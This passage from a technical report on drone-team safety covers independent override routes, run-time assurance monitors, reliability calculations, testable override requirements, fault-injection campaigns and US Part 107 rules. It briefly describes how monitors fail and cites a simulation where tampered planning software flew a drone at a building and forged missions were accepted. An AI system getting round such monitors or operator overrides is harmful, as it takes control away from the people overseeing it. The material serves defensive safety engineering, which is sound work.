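The path also broke in two smaller ways at Docklands. The pilot sent a hold command to no drones, and the connection dropped a minute later. Neither did as much harm as the delay. Orlando is the hardest case to classify, because the command was in the manual but took so many steps that it was nearly useless in flight.

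No case in the table documents a team controller that rejected a human order or sent another drone to replace one the operator had withdrawn. Light shows could hardly produce such an accident because their drones do not plan as a team, so its absence does not suggest that these failures are rare in teams that do. The evidence for them still comes mainly from hazard analysis and simulation. The cases also give no accident rate. The Docklands operator had never before cancelled a show because of wind, and its pilot had flown more than 30 times without an incident, but this record revealed little about what would happen in stronger wind.

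A show crew has some advantages over the operator of the valley search. Show drones fly fixed paths, so the crew can easily recognize one that is in the wrong place, and the crew can keep the public out from under the flight. Even so, the two pilots at Docklands took more than a minute to order a hold. The valley operator works alone with a plan that keeps changing, and might well take longer to recognize a problem. But twelve drones spread across a valley are usually much more than 1.5 metres apart, so one that drifts out of position has farther to go before it hits another.

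## Override paths and safety monitors outside the team controller

In the helicopter example, the operator's hold and recall commands both waited in the team controller's queue while it was still planning. The most direct remedy is a second route from the operator to the vehicle controllers that bypasses the team controller. This route has to work both when the team controller has crashed and when it is running normally but its plan conflicts with what the operator wants.

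An extra device is not necessarily a second route. The handheld controller in the load-carrying project, for example, works only through the ground station.

### The parts of a second route

Suppose the valley operator carries a small battery-powered box with buttons for hold, recall and land. The box has its own radio and antenna, uses a different frequency band from the main link and doesn't need the relay on the ridge. A hold command is only a few bytes long, so a slow, long-range radio is enough. Each drone carries a matching receiver connected to its autopilot.

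The autopilot then needs a rule for conflicting orders. Under a simple rule, an order from the box replaces the team controller's task and stays in force until the operator releases it, so the controller's next task cannot overwrite it.

The rule also has to be enforced where the team software cannot bypass it. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle that ran the real PX4 autopilot code. Each vehicle had a simulated safety board that read the vehicle's own sensors and vetoed dangerous commands. The researchers then tampered with the program that turns tasks into flight commands, so that it flew a drone at a building and ignored the veto.

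When that program was responsible for obeying the veto, the drone hit the building in all ten runs, at almost 5 metres per second. With the same safety board and rules, the drone stopped about 6 metres short in all ten runs when a separate gate in front of the autopilot blocked the vetoed commands. A human hold has the same weakness if the faulty software is responsible for obeying it.

However, the simulated board shared a computer with the software it was guarding, so the test does not show that the board would keep working if that computer crashed. Giacomossi and colleagues propose a separate hardware monitor on each drone, with its own physical channel to the flight controls, so that a flood of messages on the main data bus cannot block its commands. In their design the monitor sends these commands, but a designer could connect the receiver for the operator's box to the same channel.

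The aircraft should send the confirmation over the second link. The message should include what the drone is doing, such as "Drone 7 holding, height steady", because the mode alone was misleading at Docklands.

The operator also has to be able to choose which drones a command applies to:

| Address | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | Drone 7 leaves the cliff | The operator selects the wrong drone |
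| A subgroup | Every drone within 300 metres of the landing site leaves | A drone with a wrong position does not respond |
| The whole team | All twelve drones return | The drones meet on the way home |

Each drone can tell whether it is in the subgroup by comparing its own position with the circle, so the box needs no list from the team controller. Giacomossi and colleagues prepare for a return of the whole team by giving each drone its own altitude corridor in advance, based on its identification number. At Docklands, the first hold failed because the pilot had selected no drones, so a hold button should apply to the whole team unless the operator chooses otherwise.

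If the team controller is still running, the drones also have to report the override to it. Otherwise, it may send replacements or plan a route through drones that it wrongly records as having moved on.

### Handing control back

Releasing a hold can be riskier than starting one. Suppose the team controller restarts after four minutes. Its last plan may send drone 7 into an area the operator has since closed, and assume that drone 8 still has the battery it had before the hold. A safe handover could go like this:

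1. The drones keep holding while the team controller collects their positions, their battery levels and the operator's area bans.
2. The team controller makes a new plan and displays it.
3. The operator approves the plan and releases the drones, a few at a time if they are close together.
4. Each drone reports its new task. If a drone receives no task within ten seconds, it holds again and alerts the operator.

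The last step prevents the gap in which neither the operator nor the team controller is giving a drone orders.

A drone may also be badly positioned for a return to automated control. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) identifies this problem in a proposed test of an aircraft flown by a neural network. Before the network takes over, the system must check that the aircraft is far enough from the boundary and from other aircraft for the safety software to prevent a violation. The analysis also assumes that a human pilot is flying whenever someone changes the boundary.

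Approvals should also expire. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, vehicles started a mission against an intruding drone only if a human's authorization arrived while the sighting was valid. Authorizations delayed by up to ten seconds always worked, but those delayed by 20 seconds never did, because sightings expired after about 18 seconds. If the valley operator approves a plan before a four-minute hold, that approval should expire in the same way. But a time limit also restricts how long the operator can think, so Borghoff and colleagues recommend basing it on the expected decision time as well as the sensors.

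### What a shared part does to the odds

Suppose the main path fails to deliver 1% of urgent commands, and so does the second path. If the failures are independent, both paths fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%, which is one command in 10,000. Now suppose both paths use the same power supply, which fails 0.1% of the time. A command is lost if the power supply fails, or if it works but both paths fail for their own reasons:

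0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

The total is about 0.11%, or one command in 900. The power supply is ten times as reliable as either path, yet sharing it makes lost commands eleven times as common. Better radios barely help:

| Design | Urgent commands lost |
|---|---|
| Two paths with nothing in common | 0.01% |
| Two paths with one power supply | 0.11% |
| One power supply, and a second path that fails only 0.1% of the time | 0.10% |
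| One power supply and three paths | 0.10% |
| Two paths, each with its own power supply | 0.012% |

Jamming can have the same effect even if the paths share no parts. Suppose it affects 2% of missions, and each path then fails 40% of the time. On other missions each path fails only 0.2% of the time, so the average is still about 1%. But both paths fail on about 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32% of missions, which is 32 times the figure for independent failures. Using two frequency bands helps only if the jammer doesn't cover both.

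Giacomossi and colleagues use the same multiplication for the flight computers inside each drone. Each of the two channels fails about once in 10,000 hours, so the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, ten times lower than their target of 10⁻⁷ for an uncontrolled crash. However, both computers run the same navigation software. If a fault in that software stopped both once in a million hours, the total probability would be about 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times higher than the target.

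A backup can also fail long before anyone needs it. If the box's radio has a 0.1% chance of breaking on each flight and nobody checks it for 100 flights, the chance that it is broken by the end is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Sending a hold command before each take-off would reveal most such faults.

The two paths unavoidably share the operator at one end and the autopilot, motors and battery at the other. A separate circuit that cuts power to the motors would still work if the autopilot failed, but using it would make the drone fall.

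### Run-time assurance

An operator takes too long to use a second radio when two drones are five seconds from colliding. For such hazards, each aircraft needs protection that works without the operator. *Run-time assurance* uses a simple, verified monitor to replace the main controller's output with a safe action when a limit is about to be broken. Because the monitor checks each command, designers can use a main controller that is too complex to verify.

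The monitor repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. *Monitor.* It measures the drone's speed and its distance from the cliff, and reads the command the main controller wants to carry out.
2. *Switching condition.* It calculates whether the drone could still stop in time after following that command. If so, the command passes unchanged.
3. *Safe action.* If not, the monitor replaces the command, for example with an order to brake and hover.
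4. *Return.* Once the drone is safely clear of the limit, the main controller's commands pass again.

The switching condition has to allow for the distance a drone travels before it stops. In Borghoff and colleagues' tests, the drones flew at 5 metres per second and travelled about 4 metres between the veto and the stop, so the safety board's default limit of 1.5 metres would have triggered the veto far too late. The researchers therefore set the veto at 10 metres, which left about 6 metres after braking, and released the drone only above 12 metres. This gap keeps a drone near the threshold from switching back and forth constantly.

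*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) includes a backup controller in every plan for aircraft flying in formation. In each plan, the aircraft follows its intended path until a set switch time, when the backup controller takes over permanently. The backup controller must bring the aircraft to a set of states in which it can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. For example, a multirotor might hover in clear air, at least until its battery runs low, and a fixed-wing aircraft might circle.

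Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors by how they intervene. A switching monitor carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched monitor keeps control for longer, until certain criteria are met. A filtering monitor changes the command as little as possible. It chooses the command *u* that solves

minimize ‖u_wanted − u‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here *h* is the safety margin and α(h) is a function that grows with it. Suppose *h* is the distance to the cliff beyond the required minimum, and α(h) is 0.5 × *h*. The drone may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it has 10 metres of margin, at up to 2 metres per second when it has 4, and not at all when it has none. If the team controller requests 5 metres per second at a margin of 4 metres, the filter reduces it to 2. The drone slows smoothly instead of braking hard at the last moment.

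This example assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. A real margin has to account for speed as well as distance, because an aircraft can be at a permitted distance and still be closing too fast to avoid a collision.

### A neural-network wingman and its safety pilot

In their 2022 analysis, Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a test aircraft, either a modified F-16 or a Learjet, into formation beside a crewed aircraft. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the test aircraft inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor would check flight limits such as airspeed, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

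The pilot's steering commands bypass both the neural network and the filter and go to a selector, which passes either the pilot's commands or the filtered ones to the aircraft. The pilot can switch the filter off, and if the filter reports a fault, the selector gives the pilot control automatically. This design is a good model for a second route, but it also has shared parts. The pilot's request to take over passes through the flight-limit monitor to the selector, so a stuck selector could block the pilot even if the pilot's controls still worked.

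The analysis also identifies what the filter leaves to the pilot, such as keeping the aircraft out of the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues wrote the requirements before anyone had built the system, so they report no success rate. They leave the designers to set acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. Engineers have since put control barrier functions, the mathematics behind the filter, on the modified F-16, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

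A drone team cannot copy the automatic handover unchanged, because the safety pilot is sitting in the aircraft and watching it, while the valley operator may be looking at drone 3 when the monitor on drone 7 fails. Drone 7 should therefore start a fallback such as a hold and then alert the operator.

### How reliable the monitor has to be

Giacomossi and colleagues calculate what share of dangerous faults their monitor would have to catch. They assume that a flight computer develops such a fault once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor itself fails dangerously once in 100 million. If *C* is the share it catches, the target requires

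10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

so *C* has to exceed 0.9991. The monitor may miss fewer than nine faults in 10,000. To demonstrate this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need to inject about 3,300 representative faults and see the monitor catch every one. By comparison, Borghoff and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100% for a result of ten successes in ten runs.

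The time limits are just as demanding. In the example by Giacomossi and colleagues, a damaged motor starts to roll a drone over, and the monitor has 50 milliseconds to detect the fault and another 50 to respond. They estimate that a drone remains recoverable for 80 to 150 milliseconds, depending on its design. But their formula and sample values give about 93 milliseconds, so the sample drone would pass the recoverable angle just before the 100-millisecond response was complete. That drone weighs 10 kilograms, and the paper excludes very small drones because of the weight, power and space that the extra hardware needs.

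A safety monitor can fail by vetoing too many commands or too few. Borghoff and colleagues' safety board vetoes commands when its sensor readings are too old. When they held its clock at zero, the board could not calculate the age of the readings, so it vetoed every command and a healthy drone stayed on the ground in all ten runs. In a separate test of the board alone, they froze the clock at a plausible time and stopped the sensors. The board never marked the readings as old and kept using the last ones. A simple timer on the board, independent of the other computers, would prevent both problems.

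### When drones have to avoid one another

Unlike a cliff, another drone may also move to avoid a collision. If drones 7 and 8 meet head-on and their monitors make both climb, they can still collide. The monitors need a common rule, such as having the lower-numbered drone climb and the other descend.

The stopping margin also shrinks when the obstacle is another moving drone. With a veto at 10 metres and 4 metres of braking, a drone stops 6 metres from a building, but two drones flying at each other stop only 2 metres apart. If one drone's monitor fails and it keeps going, the other may not be able to avoid it by stopping. There are also many more limits to check, since a team of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 66 for twelve drones and 19,900 for 200.

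Two simulated drones collided in an early version of Borghoff and colleagues' system while their safety boards were active. Each time a sensor confirmed the target again, the software issued a new mission and sent the nearest drone. As the target moved, the nearest drone changed, so both ended up flying to the same point. Each drone measured distance with a single forward-pointing beam, but they approached each other from above, below and the side. The boards detected the dangerous tilt after the impact, but an order to hold position can't turn an overturned drone upright. The researchers corrected the task assignment and concluded that the real hardware needs to sense in all directions and act directly on the motors.

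Drones can share information instead of relying only on their own sensors. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, each drone broadcasts the space it could reach, and its neighbours check for overlaps. This takes less computing than having every drone work out the reachable space of all the others. But the broadcasts need a working radio, so a lost link between drones can weaken collision avoidance and make the team harder to command at the same time. A drone that stops receiving a neighbour's broadcasts should therefore assume that the neighbour could be anywhere in a growing area around its last known position.

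The November 2026 paper *GURU* shows what can happen when software treats separation as a preference. It describes a system developed by MSBAI, the Los Angeles company where all the paper's authors work. In GURU, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics model or algorithm makes the final decision. MSBAI has applied this design to airflow simulation, satellite tracking, nuclear reactors and aircraft teams.

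For aircraft teams, the rules so far cover only which tactics are allowed. For example, they reject a tactic if too few aircraft or radio connections remain for it. The planner handles separation between aircraft as a penalty that it weighs against other factors, like the 40-point penalty that failed to keep drone 7 away from the climbers. In one comparison, further training raised the share of successful simulated missions from 56% to 70%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. According to the paper, this is not an unconditional safety improvement, and the next step is a hard, independently checked separation limit.

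The tests with teams of 200 aircraft measured computing speed and did not involve an operator trying to stop the aircraft. One graphics processor advanced a single team by about nine steps a second, and it could also run 128 such teams at once. The paper's best evidence for the rules comes from another field, airflow simulation, where removing the rules lowered a measure of grid quality from 98% to 85%. The developer tested its own product and has an interest in good results, so the unfavourable collision figures are more credible than the general claims about safe supervision.

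### Whether an override should be absolute

If a drone has a monitor that can block the team controller's commands, designers have to decide whether the monitor may also block the operator's. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, from July 2026, argues that it should, because people can give dangerous commands when they cannot see well, lose track of where the drone is, get distracted or act recklessly. The model therefore treats an order given by voice, gesture or button as a request for a small manoeuvre.

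In the paper's example settings, a sideways movement is at most 1 metre and a climb at most half a metre. The software checks the predicted path against the terrain, other drones and speed limits. If the path is unsafe, the software tries shorter ones, and if none is safe, it blocks the request. It keeps checking during the movement and switches to an emergency hold if the drone is about to break a limit.

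This suits an operator guiding one drone near a building, but not one clearing a landing site, because moving drone 7 by 60 metres would take 60 separate requests. More fundamentally, the filter may block the command the operator needs. The model blocks a manoeuvre if its information about neighbouring drones is too old, but a radio failure makes that information old and is also a likely reason for the operator to intervene. The thrust-reverser accident on the wet runway was a similar case.

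The available evidence does not settle the dispute. The developers tested their prototype in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone, where it could stop or limit a movement when they put an obstacle in the way. They did not test it in wind or with delayed messages, and did not report how often it would block an urgently needed command.

Existing designs differ on who has final authority. In Have Leash, the pilot has it and can turn the filter off. But that pilot sits in the aircraft and can normally see the other one, while a drone operator may have only a map that is several seconds old, so the case for giving the operator absolute authority is weaker. In Borghoff and colleagues' design, the safety board has final authority, so when the clock failed, no command could get the healthy drone off the ground. GURU gives the human an override and the rules a veto, but its account of the aircraft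 teams does not specify which prevails if they conflict.

A sensible compromise is to filter manoeuvres but never a hold or a termination, which is an order that ends the flight:

| Command | What the monitor may do |
|---|---|
| Move or fly by hand | Shorten or reroute the movement, or block it and give the reason |
| Return | Change the height, route or order of return |
| Hold | Choose how to brake, but not refuse |
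| Land now | Move the landing spot a short distance, but not refuse |
| Stop the motors | Nothing |

Blocking a hold gains little, since holding is usually the monitor's own safe action. A hold can still be the wrong choice, as when the drones are already in the helicopter's path, but the screen can warn the operator and offer "clear the area" instead. The voice prototype for the intent model also checks for "stop" before it checks for directions. Stopping the motors is for cases where the drone's software or its information is no longer reliable, so having that software check the command would defeat the purpose.

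For manoeuvres, the operator could also force a blocked command by repeating it after reading why it was blocked. This takes a few seconds, which is acceptable when a helicopter is three minutes away. It would be too slow when two drones are five seconds apart, but the operator's first command would probably have come too late anyway.

### Hijacking, mistakes and falling drones

A route that takes precedence over the team controller is also attractive to an attacker. Borghoff and colleagues sent a forged mission straight to the software that assigns tasks. The software accepted it because messages in the system carried no proof of who had sent them, and a drone set off towards a building. The safety board stopped the drone in every run, but a board that only prevents collisions would not stop an attacker from sending all the drones home.

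Giacomossi and colleagues rate unauthorized control of a swarm as catastrophic, the same as a collision of several drones, and require authenticated encryption on every link. The second route also needs this encryption, plus a counter in each message so that an attacker cannot record a valid recall and resend it later. A timestamp would also work, but a drone with a wrong clock might then reject the real operator's commands. Designers can also limit the damage from a stolen box by allowing it to order only a hold, a return or a landing. The thief could still ruin the search but could not use the box to steer a drone into the helicopter.

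Mistaken use may be more common than hijacking. If operators need to stop a drone's motors on one mission in 10,000 but press the button by accident on one in 1,000, they would drop ten drones by mistake for every time they needed the button. A cover over the button, or a required second press within three seconds, could greatly reduce these accidents while adding little delay. A hold needs no such protection because the operator can release it. For the same reason, a hold can apply to all drones by default, but a motor-stop command should apply only to a drone the operator has selected.

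Even a deliberate stop does not bring a drone straight down. Without air resistance, a drone falling from a height of *h* metres takes

t = √(2h ÷ 9.8)

seconds to land. From 100 metres that is about 4.5 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel another 45 metres before hitting the ground at about 160 kilometres an hour. Air resistance reduces both the speed and the forward travel, but wind can carry the drone sideways. The operator therefore has to check the ground ahead of the drone as well as below it.

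A single button that stops every motor in the team makes sense while the drones are on the launch pad. In flight, it would drop twelve drones in different places, and the operator could not check all those places in time. Once the team is in the air, the whole-team buttons should be hold, return and land, and the operator should have to stop motors one drone at a time.

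## Requirements, tests and rules for human intervention

A customer or regulator usually demands an override before anyone has built the drone team, and the wording of that requirement determines what the engineers must later prove. The obvious wording is "The operator shall be able to override the system." A tester could show that the system meets this requirement by pressing "hold" once while the team controller is idle. The software that froze in the helicopter example would have passed that test before take-off.

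The sentence leaves open whether the order must work at any moment or only between rounds of planning, whether it covers one drone or all twelve, whether it lasts until the next plan or until the operator releases it, and whether it must take effect in one second or in sixty. A supplier could also argue that denying the next plan counts as an override.

Published requirements can be just as vague. *GURU* draws five requirements for AI in safety-critical work from nuclear, aviation and national-security documents, though it states that these sources do not form a single certification regime. One requirement is "a human who retains override authority", which is fine as a principle, but an engineer could not design a test from it.

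A testable version for the valley team might read: "With the team controller frozen and the wind at the aircraft's stated limit, a hold order shall bring every airborne drone to a hover within 6 seconds, in at least 99% of orders." Freezing the controller rules out a design that works only while the planner is working. The requirement specifies wind because the drones at Docklands received a hold order but lacked the power to carry it out. "Hover" also needs a definition, such as a ground speed below half a metre per second, or the two sides will argue about whether a drifting drone is hovering.

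Making a requirement precise also makes it narrow. A team could meet this requirement and still stop in the path of a helicopter, or fly off again ten seconds later, so the operator needs a set of requirements.

### Nine requirements

The table lists nine requirements. "Published" means that a source already recommends the requirement, at least in a narrower form. "Derived" means that the requirement follows from the valley examples and the light-show accidents and is not the text of a standard.

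| Name | Requirement | Failure it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The operator can order a hold, a recall or an area ban at any moment of the flight | A recall waits in a queue while the software plans | Published by Johnson and colleagues, widened |
| Precedence | No task from the team controller replaces a human order until the operator releases it | Drone 7 turns back to the cliff after ten seconds | Derived |
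| Persistence | An area ban binds the whole team and survives replanning, restarts and new members | Drone 8 takes drone 7's place above the climbers | Derived |
| Confirmation | The screen shows what each aircraft is doing, based on the aircraft's own report | "Hold sent" hides drones that are still moving | Derived |
| Delay | A hold takes effect within a time calculated from the hazard | The order arrives after the collision | Derived |
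| Subgroup | An order reaches every drone the operator selected and no others | Clearing one landing site ends the whole search | Derived |
| Controller failure | If the team controller stops, each drone notices, holds and still obeys the operator | Twelve drones fly on with nobody able to redirect them | Partly published by Giacomossi and colleagues |
| Abandonment | Only causes listed before take-off can recall the whole team without a human decision | One faulty sensor ends the search | Derived |
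| Resumption | A named person can restart the drones, and they never restart by themselves | Nobody can send the team back, or two people each think the other will | Partly published by Stensrud and colleagues |

The input requirement is broader than the MIT recommendation, which covers only input lost to constant replanning. The controller-failure requirement goes further than the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, in which drones return when they lose the swarm's heartbeat signal. Under the requirement, drones must also keep obeying a person. The Norwegian researchers recommend showing who has command authority, but they do not specify who may restart an interrupted task.

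Some of these requirements can conflict. Giving the operator's commands precedence would let an operator keep a drone on hold until its battery is empty, but the battery fallback has to bring the drone home. The specification therefore needs a short list of exceptions, and the operator's screen should show each exception before it takes effect.

### Setting the limits

Johnson and colleagues leave the gap between approval and execution to be determined ("[TBD]"), which is reasonable for an abstract model. For a real team, someone has to set the number, and it is best to start from the hazard.

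Suppose that a drone flies at 10 metres per second and the first sign of trouble appears when it is 200 metres from the climbers. The intervention window is 20 seconds. In trials, half of the operators detect the problem, understand it and decide within 8 seconds, but the slowest 5% need more than 14. Braking takes 2 seconds. The time left for the software and the radio is

20 − 14 − 2 = 4 seconds

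and adding the braking time gives the 6 seconds in the sample requirement. A designer who used the 8-second figure would allow the software and radio 10 seconds, and a system that took all ten would be too late for half of the operators.

A backup route has to work within the same 4 seconds. If the operator must notice that the main route has failed and reach for another device, those 4 seconds will probably have passed. A simpler design is one hold button that sends the order over both routes at once.

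Confirmation depends on how far a drone can move between position reports. A drone flying at 10 metres per second can be up to 20 metres from its symbol on the map when its last report is 2 seconds old. If the operator needs to know each position to within 20 metres, the screen has to mark any report older than 2 seconds as out of date.

The same reasoning applies to a subgroup. An order to clear everything within 300 metres of a landing site also has to catch drones that are about to fly in. If reported positions can be wrong by 10 metres and the order can take 4 seconds to arrive, the order should apply out to

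300 + 10 + (4 × 10) = 350 metres

Detecting a dead team controller is harder, because it is difficult to design a signal that both reveals a failure quickly and shows that the planner is finishing plans. A heartbeat sent after each finished plan shows that the planner works, but if a round takes ten seconds and the drones wait for two missed rounds, they may fly another 200 metres on old orders. The planner could instead send a progress mark every second during its calculation, so three missed marks would trigger a hold after about 3 seconds. But a planner that keeps restarting the same round would still send marks, so the drones also need a limit on the time since the last finished plan.

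For abandonment, the customer has to choose how many false recalls are tolerable. If the limit is one mission in a hundred, and a trigger on any one drone recalls all twelve, each drone may trigger falsely in only about one mission in 1,200, assuming false triggers are independent.

The battery sets the time limit for resumption. A drone that has flown towards home for 30 seconds needs another 30 seconds to get back, so a one-minute reserve allows at most 30 seconds between the start of a mistaken return and the moment the drones turn round. An interface that restarts drones one at a time would have trouble meeting that limit.

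These figures give the valley team a set of limits, each with a test:

| Requirement | Limit for the valley team | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The software accepts an order within half a second | Send holds at many different moments of a planning round |
| Precedence | No contrary task in 100 rounds of planning | Order drone 7 out and let the team controller replan 100 times |
| Persistence | No drone enters the banned area | Restart the team controller, then add a drone that missed the ban |
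| Confirmation | No report older than 2 seconds appears as current | Delay one drone's reports by 5 seconds |
| Delay | Every drone hovers within 6 seconds | Time each hold from the button press to the aircraft's log |
| Subgroup | Every drone within 350 metres leaves, and the others keep their tasks | Place drones 290, 340 and 370 metres from the site |
| Controller failure | A hold starts within 4 seconds, and a recall still works | Freeze the team controller during a search |
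| Abandonment | At most one false recall in 100 missions | Inject each false trigger on each drone, one at a time |
| Resumption | The group turns round within 30 seconds of a mistaken return, and no drone restarts unasked | Restore a lost link during the return, then send the release |

The two parts of the resumption test need separate runs. In one, the operator does nothing after the link returns, and the drones have to keep flying home. In the other, the operator releases them as soon as the screen shows that the link is back.

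A percentage also needs a number of trials. If a hold truly fails 1% of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of holds work, the testers need

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

or 299 holds without a failure. If one fails, they need 473 in total. It would be tempting to order twelve drones to hold 25 times and count 300 successes. But a fault in the sending software affects all twelve together, so the testers have only 25 independent trials of that software.

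### A campaign of injected faults

Most of these requirements concern behaviour during a fault, so testers have to cause the fault while somebody is giving orders. They should write down the pass mark before the test and measure the system without the fault for comparison. For each run, they should record at least when the operator pressed the button, when the autopilot accepted the order, and when the aircraft began to hover. All the logs should use the same clock, such as GPS time, because a two-second clock error is half the delay limit for the software and radio.

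Testers should kill the team controller in one test and suspend it in another. Killing it creates a failure that is easier to detect, because its network connections close and other software may respond at once. Most operating systems can suspend a program, which then keeps its connections open but does nothing, much more like a planner that has hung. The drones should start to hold within the time limit, and the operator should still be able to order a return.

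After a minute the testers let the suspended program continue. It may then send everything it had prepared at once, including tasks from before the hold. If any drone obeys one of these old tasks, the team has failed the precedence requirement, even though it passed the freeze. A time stamp on every task would let the autopilots reject the old ones.

**Forcing constant replanning.** The testers make two drones drop out and rejoin every three seconds, so that the team controller never finishes a plan, and then send holds. The moment of sending matters. Suppose a programming error loses any order that arrives during one particular fifth of a second in a ten-second round. A hold sent at random has a 2% chance of hitting that gap, and 50 random holds would miss it completely with a probability of

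0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The testers can do better by timing each hold a tenth of a second later in the round than the last. A hundred holds then cover the whole round, provided the gap stays in the same place. If restarts keep moving the gap, the testers need random timing and many more runs.

Tests of the hold command should include cutting the links to only part of the team. With twelve drones, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of connected and disconnected drones. Testing the loss of each single link and each pair of links takes 12 + 66 = 78 runs, and further runs should disconnect all the drones behind each radio relay together. In each run, the connected drones have to obey the hold, the disconnected drones have to start their own fallbacks, and the operator's screen has to name the drones that did not confirm the hold.

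One-way communication failures should be tested in separate runs. If a drone can send but not receive, its position and battery reading keep updating, but it does not respond to orders. An operator could easily mistake this for a slow response. A drone that can receive but not send may have carried out its orders even though the screen marks it as missing. Repeating a hold order to such a drone is harmless, but stopping its motors would destroy an aircraft that was working correctly.

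**Conflicting orders.** The operator orders drone 7 to hold while the team controller assigns it a new task and a colleague orders it to return. These three orders can arrive in six sequences. Testers should run all six, and the drone should follow the specification in every one. If the result depends on which message arrives last, there is no real rule of precedence.

The runs should also combine faults. In the helicopter example, neither the weak relay nor the slow planner would have caused trouble alone. Testing every combination is impossible, but a frozen controller combined with a partial link loss is an obvious choice because one power failure at the ground station could cause both.

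All of these tests can begin on a bench, with real autopilots and radios but no propellers. The testers can then fly three drones far apart over empty ground. During the flights, each drone should have its own safety pilot, with a handheld controller on a link that the testers do not interfere with.

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) has a useful list of events to inject in tests with delivery drones. ASSURE is an alliance of universities that does research for the FAA, which funded the study to inform its rules on one person supervising several drones. The research team, which included Julie Adams of the OFFSET study, wrote 38 cases of unexpected events and ten of distractions for one supervisor with up to 100 identical delivery drones. The distractions help because an operator who knows that the next fault is coming will respond faster than one who is answering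 a phone call. At least some runs should therefore catch the operator by surprise.

### What simulation can show

Simulation is the only practical way to run most of these tests. A computer can repeat a hold thousands of times, step through a planning round in exact intervals, and crash simulated drones without damaging real ones. Simulation suits questions of logic, such as whether the area ban still applies after a restart or whether the order of three messages changes the result. If a simulated team breaks such a rule, the fault is worth fixing without waiting for a flight test.

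Passing a simulated test is much weaker evidence because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, a simulation reveals only what someone is specifically testing. They list assumptions that commonly limit such studies: fixed configurations, few adverse conditions, simplified flight dynamics and reliable automation. The last is a particular problem here because a simulator with a perfectly reliable team controller cannot test an override of a faulty one.

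The research on people supervising several drones has much the same weakness. ASSURE reviewed about 100 papers and found no field study in which vehicles flew missions like those operators plan. Most experiments with people used simulators without realistic aircraft control and dynamics. Participants supervised groups of two to twenty vehicles and generally had neither a US drone-pilot qualification nor other aviation experience. Many experiments measured accuracy or asked participants how hard they had worked, but very few counted the collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations that an override is meant to prevent.

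The hundred-robot field study that Adams and colleagues published a year later includes no stopping times, and ASSURE's project did not provide them either. Its plan included a simulation with human operators, but a revision in September 2021 dropped that task and expanded the computer modelling. The team then modelled a supervisor's workload for the delivery fleet and for up to 11 mixed drones that coordinate to set controlled fires along a ridge. According to the report, these models help to decide which experiments with people to run next. They are a poor basis for a delay limit because they simulate the operator as well as the drones.

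Flight tests include real wind, radios and batteries, but a team that flies 20 tests a week would need about 15 weeks to complete 299 holds. Simulation and flight tests work best together if the testers first run the same small set of cases in both. If a hold takes 0.6 seconds in the simulator and 1.4 seconds in the air, they can correct the simulator before relying on it for the next thousand runs. This comparison can still miss faults, such as the random take-off fault that the HIFuzz team never saw in simulation.

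### One pilot, one small drone

The law on these questions is less specific than the nine requirements. In the United States, the main rules for civil drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) are in Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2016, text current to 10 June 2026). Section 107.35 forbids a person to fly, or act as pilot in command of, more than one unmanned aircraft at a time. Visual observers, who help a pilot keep a drone in sight, are also limited to one aircraft at a time. The valley search would need twelve pilots unless the FAA waives the rule.

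Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, a commentary by a US aviation lawyer, describes the waiver as the normal way to fly a swarm. The same firm's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application Swarming Drones* reproduces the FAA's sample application for a small group of octocopters, with a warning that it fits only the hazards of that scenario. Applicants have to explain why their operation would be safe, so the FAA could require one operator to have an independent way to stop the drones and accept a different safeguard from another. Australia also approves operators individually, as it did with the Docklands company.

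Several other sections deal with the pilot's power to intervene:

- The pilot in command has the final authority over the operation and must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules (107.19).
- In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in Part 107 as far as the emergency requires (107.21).
- Before the flight, the pilot must check that all control links between the ground station and the aircraft work (107.49).
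- The drone must give way to all other aircraft (107.37).

These rules give the pilot wide legal authority and a clear reason to use it when a helicopter approaches. They require that the pilot be able to intervene, but they do not require a way to do so that bypasses the team controller. Part 107 defines a control station as an interface through which the pilot controls the flight path, and a screen that passes every order to the team software seems to meet that definition. If a team does have a second radio link to the ground station, the pre-flight rule appears to require checking it, which would catch a backup link that failed several flights ago.

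The strictest wording in Part 107 protects against an unqualified human at the controls. A person without a pilot certificate may fly only under the direct supervision of a pilot who can "immediately take direct control". That would be a good starting point for an override requirement, but Part 107 contains no matching sentence for software that steers the aircraft.

Its reporting rule also limits what regulators can learn. A pilot must report an accident within ten days if it causes serious injury, makes someone lose consciousness, or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Under that section, a US operator who lost control of 400 drones over empty water would not have to report it. Neither would an operator whose team did not respond to a recall command for five minutes and then landed safely, although designers of override paths would want to study that event.

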